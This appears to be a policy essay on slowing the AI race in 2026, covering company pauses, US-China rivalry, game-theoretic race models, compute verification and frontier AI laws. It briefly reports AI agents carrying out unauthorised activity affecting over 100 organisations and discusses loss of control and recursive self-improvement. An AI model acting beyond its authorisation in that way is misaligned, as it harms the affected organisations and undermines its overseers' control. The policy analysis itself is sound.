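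Amodei's estimate of the cost is his own, but outsiders can confirm part of the delay. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and said it was too dangerous for general release, so at least two of the four months are on the public record. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's caution therefore gave defenders several months to prepare before they faced much the same capability from a developer it does not control.

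The delay Amodei announced on 30 November moved the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model from November to January. Anthropic is using the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Nolan reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

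Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision. Rumours had spread the weekend before that Anthropic's AI had found ways to defeat encryption, but they can't explain the delay, because Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed it a month earlier. The summer's incidents and the unauthorised access to Mythos may still have influenced the company.

The delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because the company can use the same computing power to improve existing models or serve customers while pretraining is on hold. Anthropic has also held back the general release of some newer models, which Amodei says caused "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But it launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading.

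The 14-day waiting period is a small trial of the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it in research to make future models more capable. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the time lost depends on how much better the new one is. If the new model would make research 10% faster, the wait loses little more than one day of progress. If it would double the speed, the wait loses seven days. The rule therefore slows Anthropic most when AI is speeding up research most, as a limit on recursive self-improvement should.

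The rule reasonably exempts alignment, security and safety work, but the same experiment can often serve both safety and capability, and Anthropic decides how to classify it. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Amodei names nobody who will check compliance with the 14 days or publish a log of which jobs used the new model. An embedded evaluator could do both. The blog also quotes Amodei's own view that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

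### How much restraint the pauses prove

| What the company held back in 2026 | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos-class models | About four months | In advance, to build safeguards |
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning and its largest planned run | About two weeks or more | Incident |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Several weeks | Incident |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days | Incident |
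| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Poor results in safety tests |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | In advance, to improve security and alignment |

Two companies in a fierce race stopped valuable work while their rivals carried on. A hopeful reader can take this as evidence that racing is not always the better choice, and against the fatalist's claim that competition makes any restraint impossible. The companies' conduct also fits the models in which a developer slows down once the danger is high enough or its lead is large enough.

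The pauses that followed incidents are the weakest part of this case. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Further break-ins could bring lawsuits and tougher laws, so a company in that position has good reasons to stop and fix its systems even if it never thinks about human extinction. These pauses show that companies respond to harm they can already see, but the catastrophes Amodei and Altman warn about might not begin with a small accident that leaves time to respond.

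Anthropic's delays are better evidence of restraint, because the company gave something up in response to a forecast. But it had a lead of several months when it held back Mythos, and in October, when it disclosed the pretraining delay, its best model was tied for first on Epoch's index. Both delays are consistent with its February policy of stopping only when its competitive position allows it. Meta's delay of Muse might show restraint by a company further behind, although such a company also has ordinary reasons to hold back a model that isn't ready.

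The pauses were short, and the companies chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to start again. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted less than four weeks in total. Anthropic would need nearly nine six-week delays to gain a year, and the world would gain much of that time only if rivals matched them.

Outsiders can check some of what companies do. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, and METR has worked inside Anthropic and reviewed OpenAI's internal systems. A company could also easily let outsiders measure a delay by giving an embedded evaluator its original schedule in advance and letting the evaluator report any change.

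The hopeful reading is therefore stronger on whether companies can pause at all, but the sceptical reading is stronger on how much the pauses achieved. Anthropic's decision in January on whether to extend its delay could provide better evidence. If it extends the delay after rivals have released stronger models, it will have held back without a lead, even though its own policy no longer requires it to.

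## Rivalry between states, and what an AI agreement would need

A national law can stop one country's companies from racing each other, but it does not bind foreign rivals. Americans who give this as a reason not to slow down usually mean China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States was ahead in AI and "must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). An official in Beijing could conclude from this that China should hurry, even if Bessent was thinking only of defence.

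### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Both can end up in an arms race that neither wanted.

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) describes two conditions that make the dilemma worse. One is that attack is easier than defence, so a state that waits may lose before it can respond. The other is that defensive preparations look like offensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade another country, but tanks bought to protect a border can also be used to cross it. When both conditions hold, even two peaceful states have reason to fear each other.

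Defensive and offensive work on AI look very much alike. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software, so that engineers can fix them, can also find flaws in a rival's software. Bessent called American companies' work at the frontier the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but the same work would give the United States better tools for attacking China.

AI is also hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments can count planes and missiles but have only imprecise tests of AI. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is stronger, and both could enter a crisis expecting to win.

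It is less clear whether AI makes attack easier than defence. AI might help someone design a biological weapon, or help a state find the submarines that its rival relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect any advantage to be brief because spies will steal the technology behind it. But a government that mistakenly fears a first strike can still be quick to launch its own weapons.

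### "If we slow down, China wins"

This argument depends on five premises:

1. The first country to build superintelligence will be able to dominate the others.
2. China is trying to build it, or soon will be.
3. China would continue at much the same speed if the United States slowed down.
4. The American lead is too small to survive a useful slowdown.
5. A Chinese victory would be worse than the added danger of a race.

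ChinaTalk offers the most detailed evidence on the American lead and how much China's speed depends on American work. It cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. It then uses a calculation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, to estimate what the gap would be if China could not follow American work. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones. That advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past.

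IFP estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Adding 6.5 months to the gap Epoch measured also gives 13 or 14 months.

There is little evidence on how much distillation helps, and IFP relied partly on experiments the Chinese company DeepSeek ran with its R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects following saves China more than 6.5 months, because Chinese developers also copy proven techniques and buy training data after its price has fallen. But Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best models private for months. ChinaTalk therefore thinks the present gap is about nine months. If so, and if the advantage in computing power is worth only 13 months, following saves China about four months instead of six or seven.

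Following the leading developers may also be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. However, these defences mainly hide a model's reasoning, and customers who use a model to write software can still see its code and actions. Chinese developers can learn from those, and coding is among the most important skills for automating AI research.

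Chinese developers' dependence on American models affects how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. Suppose the lead is seven months, and American companies halve their speed for a year, making six months' worth of progress at today's pace. If Chinese developers make 12 months' worth, the lead shrinks to one month. If they slow by a quarter because they have fewer new American models to learn from, they make nine months' worth, and the lead shrinks to four months.

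ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power or automated research would use up part of their lead over Chinese developers, but probably not all of it. Longer delays before release could use up even less of the lead, because they would also deprive Chinese developers of models to copy. But such delays would not slow how fast capabilities grow inside American companies, so they would do little to reduce the risk of losing control there.

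This evidence weakens the claim that China would continue at the same speed, but only for a limited slowdown. China's dependence holds it back only until its developers catch up, after which they could keep improving as fast as their own computing power allowed.

### What China is trying to build

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. The Chinese government's 2025 "AI Plus" plan is mainly about getting industry and public services to use AI. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi Jinping called on China and the United States to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, though a government might also say this because it wanted its rival to slow down.

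China's chip purchases are better evidence than its speeches of whether it is racing to build AI. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy with a licence, because it wants to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government in an all-out race would probably take every good chip it could get. But Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad, so the low number of orders does not prove that they lacked chips.

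Some Chinese companies have more ambitious plans than their government. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

American policy could also change China's aims. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, accepts that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but argues that a country's behaviour influences what its opponent does. If China is not yet racing, an American crash programme could give it a reason to start.

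### Is a decisive lead worth the risk?

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the free world should race to build superintelligence because it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and the free world's survival would depend on getting it first. He also argued that a large lead would give a country time for safety work, whereas a country only a couple of months ahead could not risk stopping to fix a dangerous system. This second argument is the best reason for someone who fears AI to support racing, but it works only if the leader builds a large lead and then agrees to use it for safety work.

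Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would let one country dominate all others, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before it is finished. A system able to overpower a foreign state might also be too powerful for its makers to control. If they did control it, they could use it to escape their own democracy's limits on power. Katzke and Futerman therefore see the race as a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate.

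*Against racing to AGI* adds that the first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less a country loses by letting a rival build AGI first.

### When states prefer to stop

Roussel and colleagues' model, which has not undergone peer review, shows how these considerations fit together. Two states each choose to race or pause, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. C is the cost of losing control, as a multiple of what a state gains by winning safely. Roussel and colleagues' formulas give these thresholds:

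| Situation | Mutual pause is stable if C is at least | A state pauses even if its rival races if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, loser gets 30% of the winner's payoff | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, winner takes everything, twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Unequal rivals, winner takes everything | 2.8 | 4.3 for the leader, 13.4 for the laggard |

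In the last row, the leader would win 73% of the time if both states paused. The laggard is harder to persuade to pause because racing while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 27% to 62%, whereas the same choice raises the leader's chance only from 73% to 92%. A large American lead might therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

These thresholds probably make a pause look too easy, because the model assumes that two states that pause still reach superintelligence, without risk, and that each is as likely to win as if both had raced. A real moratorium would delay the benefits of AI and might end before anyone had found a safe method. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a moratorium at present, but expect more as fear of losing control grows. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence delayed until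 it was demonstrably safe. The White House has so far shown little interest in a delay.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result. In his model, first circulated in December 2025, the race is already under way and each side must decide when to deploy AGI. A catastrophe would destroy both sides, whoever caused it. If waiting doesn't make the catastrophe less likely, a state expects the same loss whether it waits or deploys. However large that loss is, only the prize affects the decision. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range where states deploy even though they expect to lose on balance. He also predicts that smaller disasters would not stop the race, because the winner would still take nearly everything.

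Tan's result differs from the others because it assumes that waiting doesn't help. In the worked example near the start, racing against a racing rival added 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, so a large enough loss outweighed the gain. If racing added nothing to that chance, no loss would be large enough to outweigh the gain. The assumption seems too strong for the United States and China. Either country could cause a catastrophe, so there should be less danger when only one is rushing. If China depends on following American work, an American slowdown would also slow China.

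| Work | States prefer to stop when |
|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Each trusts the other to stop |
| *Against racing to AGI* | The rival is not certain to race |
| Abraham, Kavner and Moon (RAND) | The cost of misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first |
| Roussel and colleagues | The cost of losing control exceeds a threshold, which is lower when winning matters less |
| Tan | A state that deploys unsafely faces liability of twice its own loss in a catastrophe, or the winner must share enough of the prize |

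No court could collect damages on that scale from a superpower, so sharing the prize seems the more practical of Tan's remedies for states. A treaty could promise the loser access to medicines and other benefits of AI, but that promise would be as hard to enforce as the windfall clause for companies.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way to stop a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect that if a state sees a rival trying to dominate through AI, it will sabotage the effort, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. Expecting this response should deter states from trying. They think this situation already exists and call it Mutual Assured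 AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

This kind of deterrence needs no treaty and little goodwill. But several critics, including Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), doubt it would be reliable. A bid for AI dominance would be harder to recognise than a nuclear attack because it could take place inside ordinary data centres, with no agreed threshold for a rival to watch for. A state could strike too early because of a false alarm, or too late. A cyberattack might also delay the victim by only a few weeks if it had backup copies of its models.

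Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They think a government might take the risk if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat would therefore be least believable early on, when sabotage would be safest, and most believable in a crisis that could end in war.

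Threats of sabotage could also make inspections harder. If a government tells its rival where its data centres are and what runs in them, the rival learns what to target. The government might therefore hide or disperse its data centres.

### What inspectors could count

An agreement needs a limit that each side can check. Inspectors can't easily measure how dangerous a model is, so most proposals limit computing power instead. A treaty could cap the computing used in a single training run, or the share of a company's computing that goes to research.

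| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips as they leave the factory | Who owns large numbers of new chips | Smuggled chips and those sold before the agreement |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | Small sites, and what any site is computing |
| Inspections and checks on training records | Whether a declared run followed the rules | Work on undeclared chips |
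| Reports from staff and embedded evaluators | Plans, research methods and secret projects | Projects that no willing witness knows about |

A register of chips would be a good place to start monitoring an AI agreement because Taiwan makes a large share of the most advanced ones. China is trying to produce its own, which would make the register less complete unless inspectors could also visit Chinese factories.

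A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts of electricity, so its power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. A site with 750 chips needs about one megawatt and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Running at 40% of their rated speed, those 750 chips would take a little over two years to do as much computation as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The threat from one such site is minor, but it would become serious if 100 of them were used together.

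In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips are doing. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training and check that the results matched the snapshots. This would take much less computation than repeating the whole run, but inspectors would need chips that nobody had tampered with. They would also need a secure way to examine valuable models, because American companies would fear theft and Chinese companies would fear espionage.

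Recursive self-improvement would be especially hard to police because the same chips and models can both write software for customers and design better AI. Inspectors would need to see how a company uses its own models, which is closer to the work of an evaluator embedded in the company than to counting missiles. They would also have to lower any cap on training compute over time, since better methods let developers achieve the same results with less computing.

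### How fast a breach could pay off

Inspectors have to detect cheating before it produces an advantage that the other side can't reverse. Building a large secret data centre would probably take a year or more, which gives a rival time to notice. But a country that already had registered chips could expel the inspectors and start a forbidden training run the same day. Tan warns that verification can slow the race during development but still leave it unstable near the end, when one side might break out.

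Suppose a state secretly doubles its speed while its rival keeps to the agreed pace, and inspectors take three months to find out. The cheating state gains a lead equal to three months of progress at the agreed pace. A rival that has kept its researchers and chips could then speed up too, and might catch up. If automated research were already making AI improve many times faster, the lead gained in those three months could be decisive. An agreement would therefore be easier to enforce before AI research is fully automated.

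The parties should decide in advance how to respond to a suspected breach. A sensible sequence would begin with an urgent inspection, continue with trade penalties, and finally allow the other side to resume development. As in any repeated game, the threat of that last step is the strongest deterrent, but carrying it out ends the agreement, so it should not be used over ambiguous evidence such as a disputed electricity reading.

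Trade penalties would work differently for the United States and China. The United States already denies China its best chips, so it can't threaten to withhold them, though it could offer China more chips in return for inspections. China could restrict exports of the rare earths that American manufacturers need, as it did in 2025.

### Talks and chip controls at the end of 2026

The two governments are still a long way from such an agreement. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Before the November meeting, Bessent said another aim of the talks would be to share good methods of testing advanced models, according to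 Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included the promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The promise would be hard to check, because an outsider can't see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it, and it does nothing to slow AI development.

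Trump's position on wider rules is unclear. At the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Soon afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars in value.

On the day the two men met, a new American rule on chips took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power abroad that they could not buy. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with Chinese or certain other foreign owners. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres already above the limit have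 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

Amodei supports chip controls because they widen the American lead, which gives the United States more room to slow down. But the controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which would be harder to track under a future agreement. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rule. The rule also formally removed a control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), though that control was part of a Biden-era regulation the government had never enforced.

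At home, the White House prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). On 3 December its officials met the companies that had signed the September accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Chinese inspectors would have no role in these audits or controls.

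Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. One modest step would be for their governments to notify each other before their companies begin very large training runs, as the United States and Russia still do before missile launches. The notices would not slow anyone down, but each government could compare them with what its satellites and spies had found, and begin to learn whether the other was telling the truth.

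## Laws that bind every competitor

The five companies usually counted as frontier developers are all American, so Congress could bind them all without a treaty. A law slows a race if it makes racing worse for a developer than going slowly. In the earlier example with L = 50, a developer gained 10 by racing instead of going slowly if its rival went slowly, and 20 if its rival raced. An expected fine between 10 and 20 would turn that prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and one above 20 would make going slowly the best choice whatever the rival did. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if inspectors caught half of all breaches, the fine would have to exceed 20 for the first effect and 40 for the second.

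Fines work badly when winning the race would give a decisive advantage, because the winner may be too powerful to punish and a catastrophe may leave nobody to collect the fine. The strictest proposals would let officials stop dangerous work before it begins.

### The companies' own proposals

Amodei calls his five principles of November 2026 "an early outline" of a law. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). OpenAI proposed two principles on the same day. One would limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, and the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The other would require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold.

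| Proposal | What it would bind | Who would enforce it | What lawmakers would have to define |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: risk assessments | Training, internal use and release of new frontier models | Government | Which incidents are serious enough to publish |
| Amodei: testing and audits | The same three stages | An agency, or testers it approves | How much risk is unacceptable |
| Amodei: embedded evaluators | Companies' safety work | Independent evaluators | Who chooses and pays them |
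| Amodei: waiting period | Using a much stronger model to improve the next one, for 60 to 90 days | An agency that could extend the wait | What counts as much stronger |
| Amodei: capability standards | Training and deployment above set levels | An authority able to stop either | The levels and the safeguards |
| OpenAI: limits relative to people | How capable any AI becomes | Nobody named | The limit, and how to compare AI with people |
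| OpenAI: safeguards at thresholds | Progress past each threshold | Nobody named | The thresholds, and how much proof is enough |

OpenAI's limit on capability goes further than Amodei's principles in that it would apply even to a perfectly aligned AI. OpenAI's reason is that people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Such a limit could also weaken the race, because companies that were behind could catch up once the leader reached it, so getting there first would be less of an advantage.

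A limit on every competitor would work only if someone enforced it. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international agency, similar to the one for nuclear energy, to inspect the most powerful systems. They also warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar", as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported. OpenAI's new proposal doesn't include such an agency. Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

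### Standards that rise with capability

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can win by cutting its precautions. A standard that sets a minimum level of safety for each level of capability removes that option. Competition then encourages developers to finish their safety work faster, because they have to finish it before they can advance.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). They fear companies would continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval".

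Lawmakers have mostly used computing power as a substitute for capability. California's SB 53 and the main federal bill both cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company knows that number before training starts, and an inspector can check it. But Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about an eighth as many in two years, so its developer could stay below the threshold.

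When it is unclear whether a model is safe, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI's rule would require the developer to show that its safeguards are sufficient, so the developer would have to stop. The federal bill would require the government to justify an emergency order against the model, so the developer would be allowed to continue.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next

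Amodei compares his waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from accelerating out of control (Freedom Bunker). Under a 90-day wait, a model can't start helping with its successor until 90 days after its own training ends. If designing and training the successor takes another 90 days, a company can complete about two generations a year instead of four. If automation cuts that work to ten days, the company can still complete fewer than four a year, compared with 36 without the wait.

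Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI calls the proposed waits "too fast" and thinks AI progress could still accelerate dramatically. He is partly right, because a 90-day wait prevents a rapid series of very short generations but still allows each generation to be a much larger step than today's. Researchers would also have only three months to study a system that might be far harder to understand than the last one.

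A company might avoid the wait by improving a model in many small steps, none large enough to trigger it. An agency could prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that completed a wait, so that small improvements add up.

Another objection is that computing power accumulates during a slowdown and allows a sudden jump afterwards. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, it grows by about 40% during a 90-day wait and fourfold during a one-year pause. After the year-long pause, the company could immediately train a model with four times the computing power, skipping the intermediate models that researchers would have studied.

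This is a good reason to raise limits in steps, with tests at each step, but a weaker reason to have no limits. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger training runs, and the extra safety research done during the pause would still be useful afterward. The objection is strongest against a long pause with a fixed end date.

### Audits and disclosure

Outside checks make it harder for a company to race in secret, so they can help rivals trust each other, as in a stag hunt. But Gan's model suggests they do much less to slow companies that gain by racing openly.

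An auditor may have an incentive to misreport, especially if the company it checks chooses and pays it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

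A June 2026 draft of the federal bill would let a government centre license AI auditors and revoke the licence of any that lost its independence. It would also make auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Without some protection, few firms would risk auditing a frontier developer. But complete immunity removes one reason to be careful, so the threat of losing the licence would have to be credible. Gujarat's other remedies, assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund, would suit an industry with five main customers.

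Embedded evaluators can see more than an auditor who visits once a year, including plans and unfinished models, but they may come to sympathise with the people they work beside. Regular rotation would reduce that risk, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

In the race models, disclosing internal capabilities can deter secret racing, but it can also lead closely matched rivals to take more risks. One solution is for companies to report their capabilities in full to a regulator. The regulator would tell competitors only whether each company was keeping to the agreed pace.

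### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, but a company cannot pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when a small accident shows that a company risked a much larger one, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk.

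Suppose an accident causes $10 million in damage and shows that the company ran a one in 1,000 chance of causing $50 trillion in harm. The expected harm was $50 billion, so the court would charge the company roughly that much in punitive damages. The company would then have a reason to prevent disasters it could never pay for. But a court would struggle to estimate the one in 1,000 chance, and the punitive damages would be 5,000 times the actual damage, when the US Supreme Court has said they should rarely reach ten times.

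American nuclear law offers a model for compulsory insurance. Each reactor operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes, up to a total of about $16 billion, so each has a reason to care how safely the others work. A similar pool for frontier AI could make a careful company pay for a reckless rival's mistake, so it would have a strong interest in the rival's audits.

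The nuclear system also limits what the industry must pay, so the public would bear the rest of a very large loss. An AI pool with a low limit would have the same fault, and companies might treat it as permission to take the larger risks. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability alone cannot ensure safety.

### Permission for rivals to slow down together

American competition law could prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down. It forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and an agreement to delay new models could count as such a restriction, even if the companies' motive was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors could not defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

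Congress could exempt agreements to slow AI from antitrust law. This would make it easier for companies in a stag hunt to cooperate, but would do little in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company gains by breaking the agreement. Companies could also use an exemption to protect their profits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so.

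A safe exemption would therefore cover only named activities, such as training runs above a certain size, and would exclude prices and safety features. The companies would publish their agreement, and a regulator would approve it for a limited time. A law that imposed the slowdown directly would avoid much of this problem, and companies can already lobby together for one.

### What current laws require

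The table compares the main laws with two bills before Congress.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | Power to stop a model | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Yes, on the EU market | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety policy, report incidents and risks from internal use | No | None |
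| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety policy, report incidents | No | None |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | In committee | Report on risks and incidents, with audits for the largest developers | Yes, in an emergency | None in ordinary times |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026 | Stop advanced development until federal rules exist | Yes | A temporary pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence |

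The EU has the strongest powers already in force. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test general-purpose models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. For Anthropic, 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate. But the EU's AI Act mostly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so it gives the Commission much less control over a model that a company uses only for its own research.

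California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban but kept the reporting requirements. Illinois has also passed a bill, SB 315, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

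Critics warn that stricter laws would drive development abroad. Rules about sales carry less of this risk, because a company that moves must still obey them to keep its customers. A company may instead withhold a product, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its models out of the EU, citing uncertain regulation, but went on developing them. Limits on training are easier to escape by moving, although few countries have enough chips and electricity for a frontier developer. Congress could apply such limits to American companies wherever they train, and use export controls to keep chips from companies that leave.

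### The federal bill and the states

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. It would also set civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day and make wilful violations a crime, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter, so the threat of prosecution may deter such a company more than the fine.

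Unlike a standing limit on the pace of AI research, an emergency power would let the government act only after it had found an imminent danger, which might be too late if research were already accelerating. Politico reported in November that Trahan was adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Those requirements would reveal more about the process but would not slow it.

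The bill's sponsors also disagree about preemption, the overriding of state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would keep more protective state laws and replace only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

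The White House has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Trump ordered the Justice Department in December to challenge state laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center says the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In February 2026, the White House also told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Republican Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill. The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

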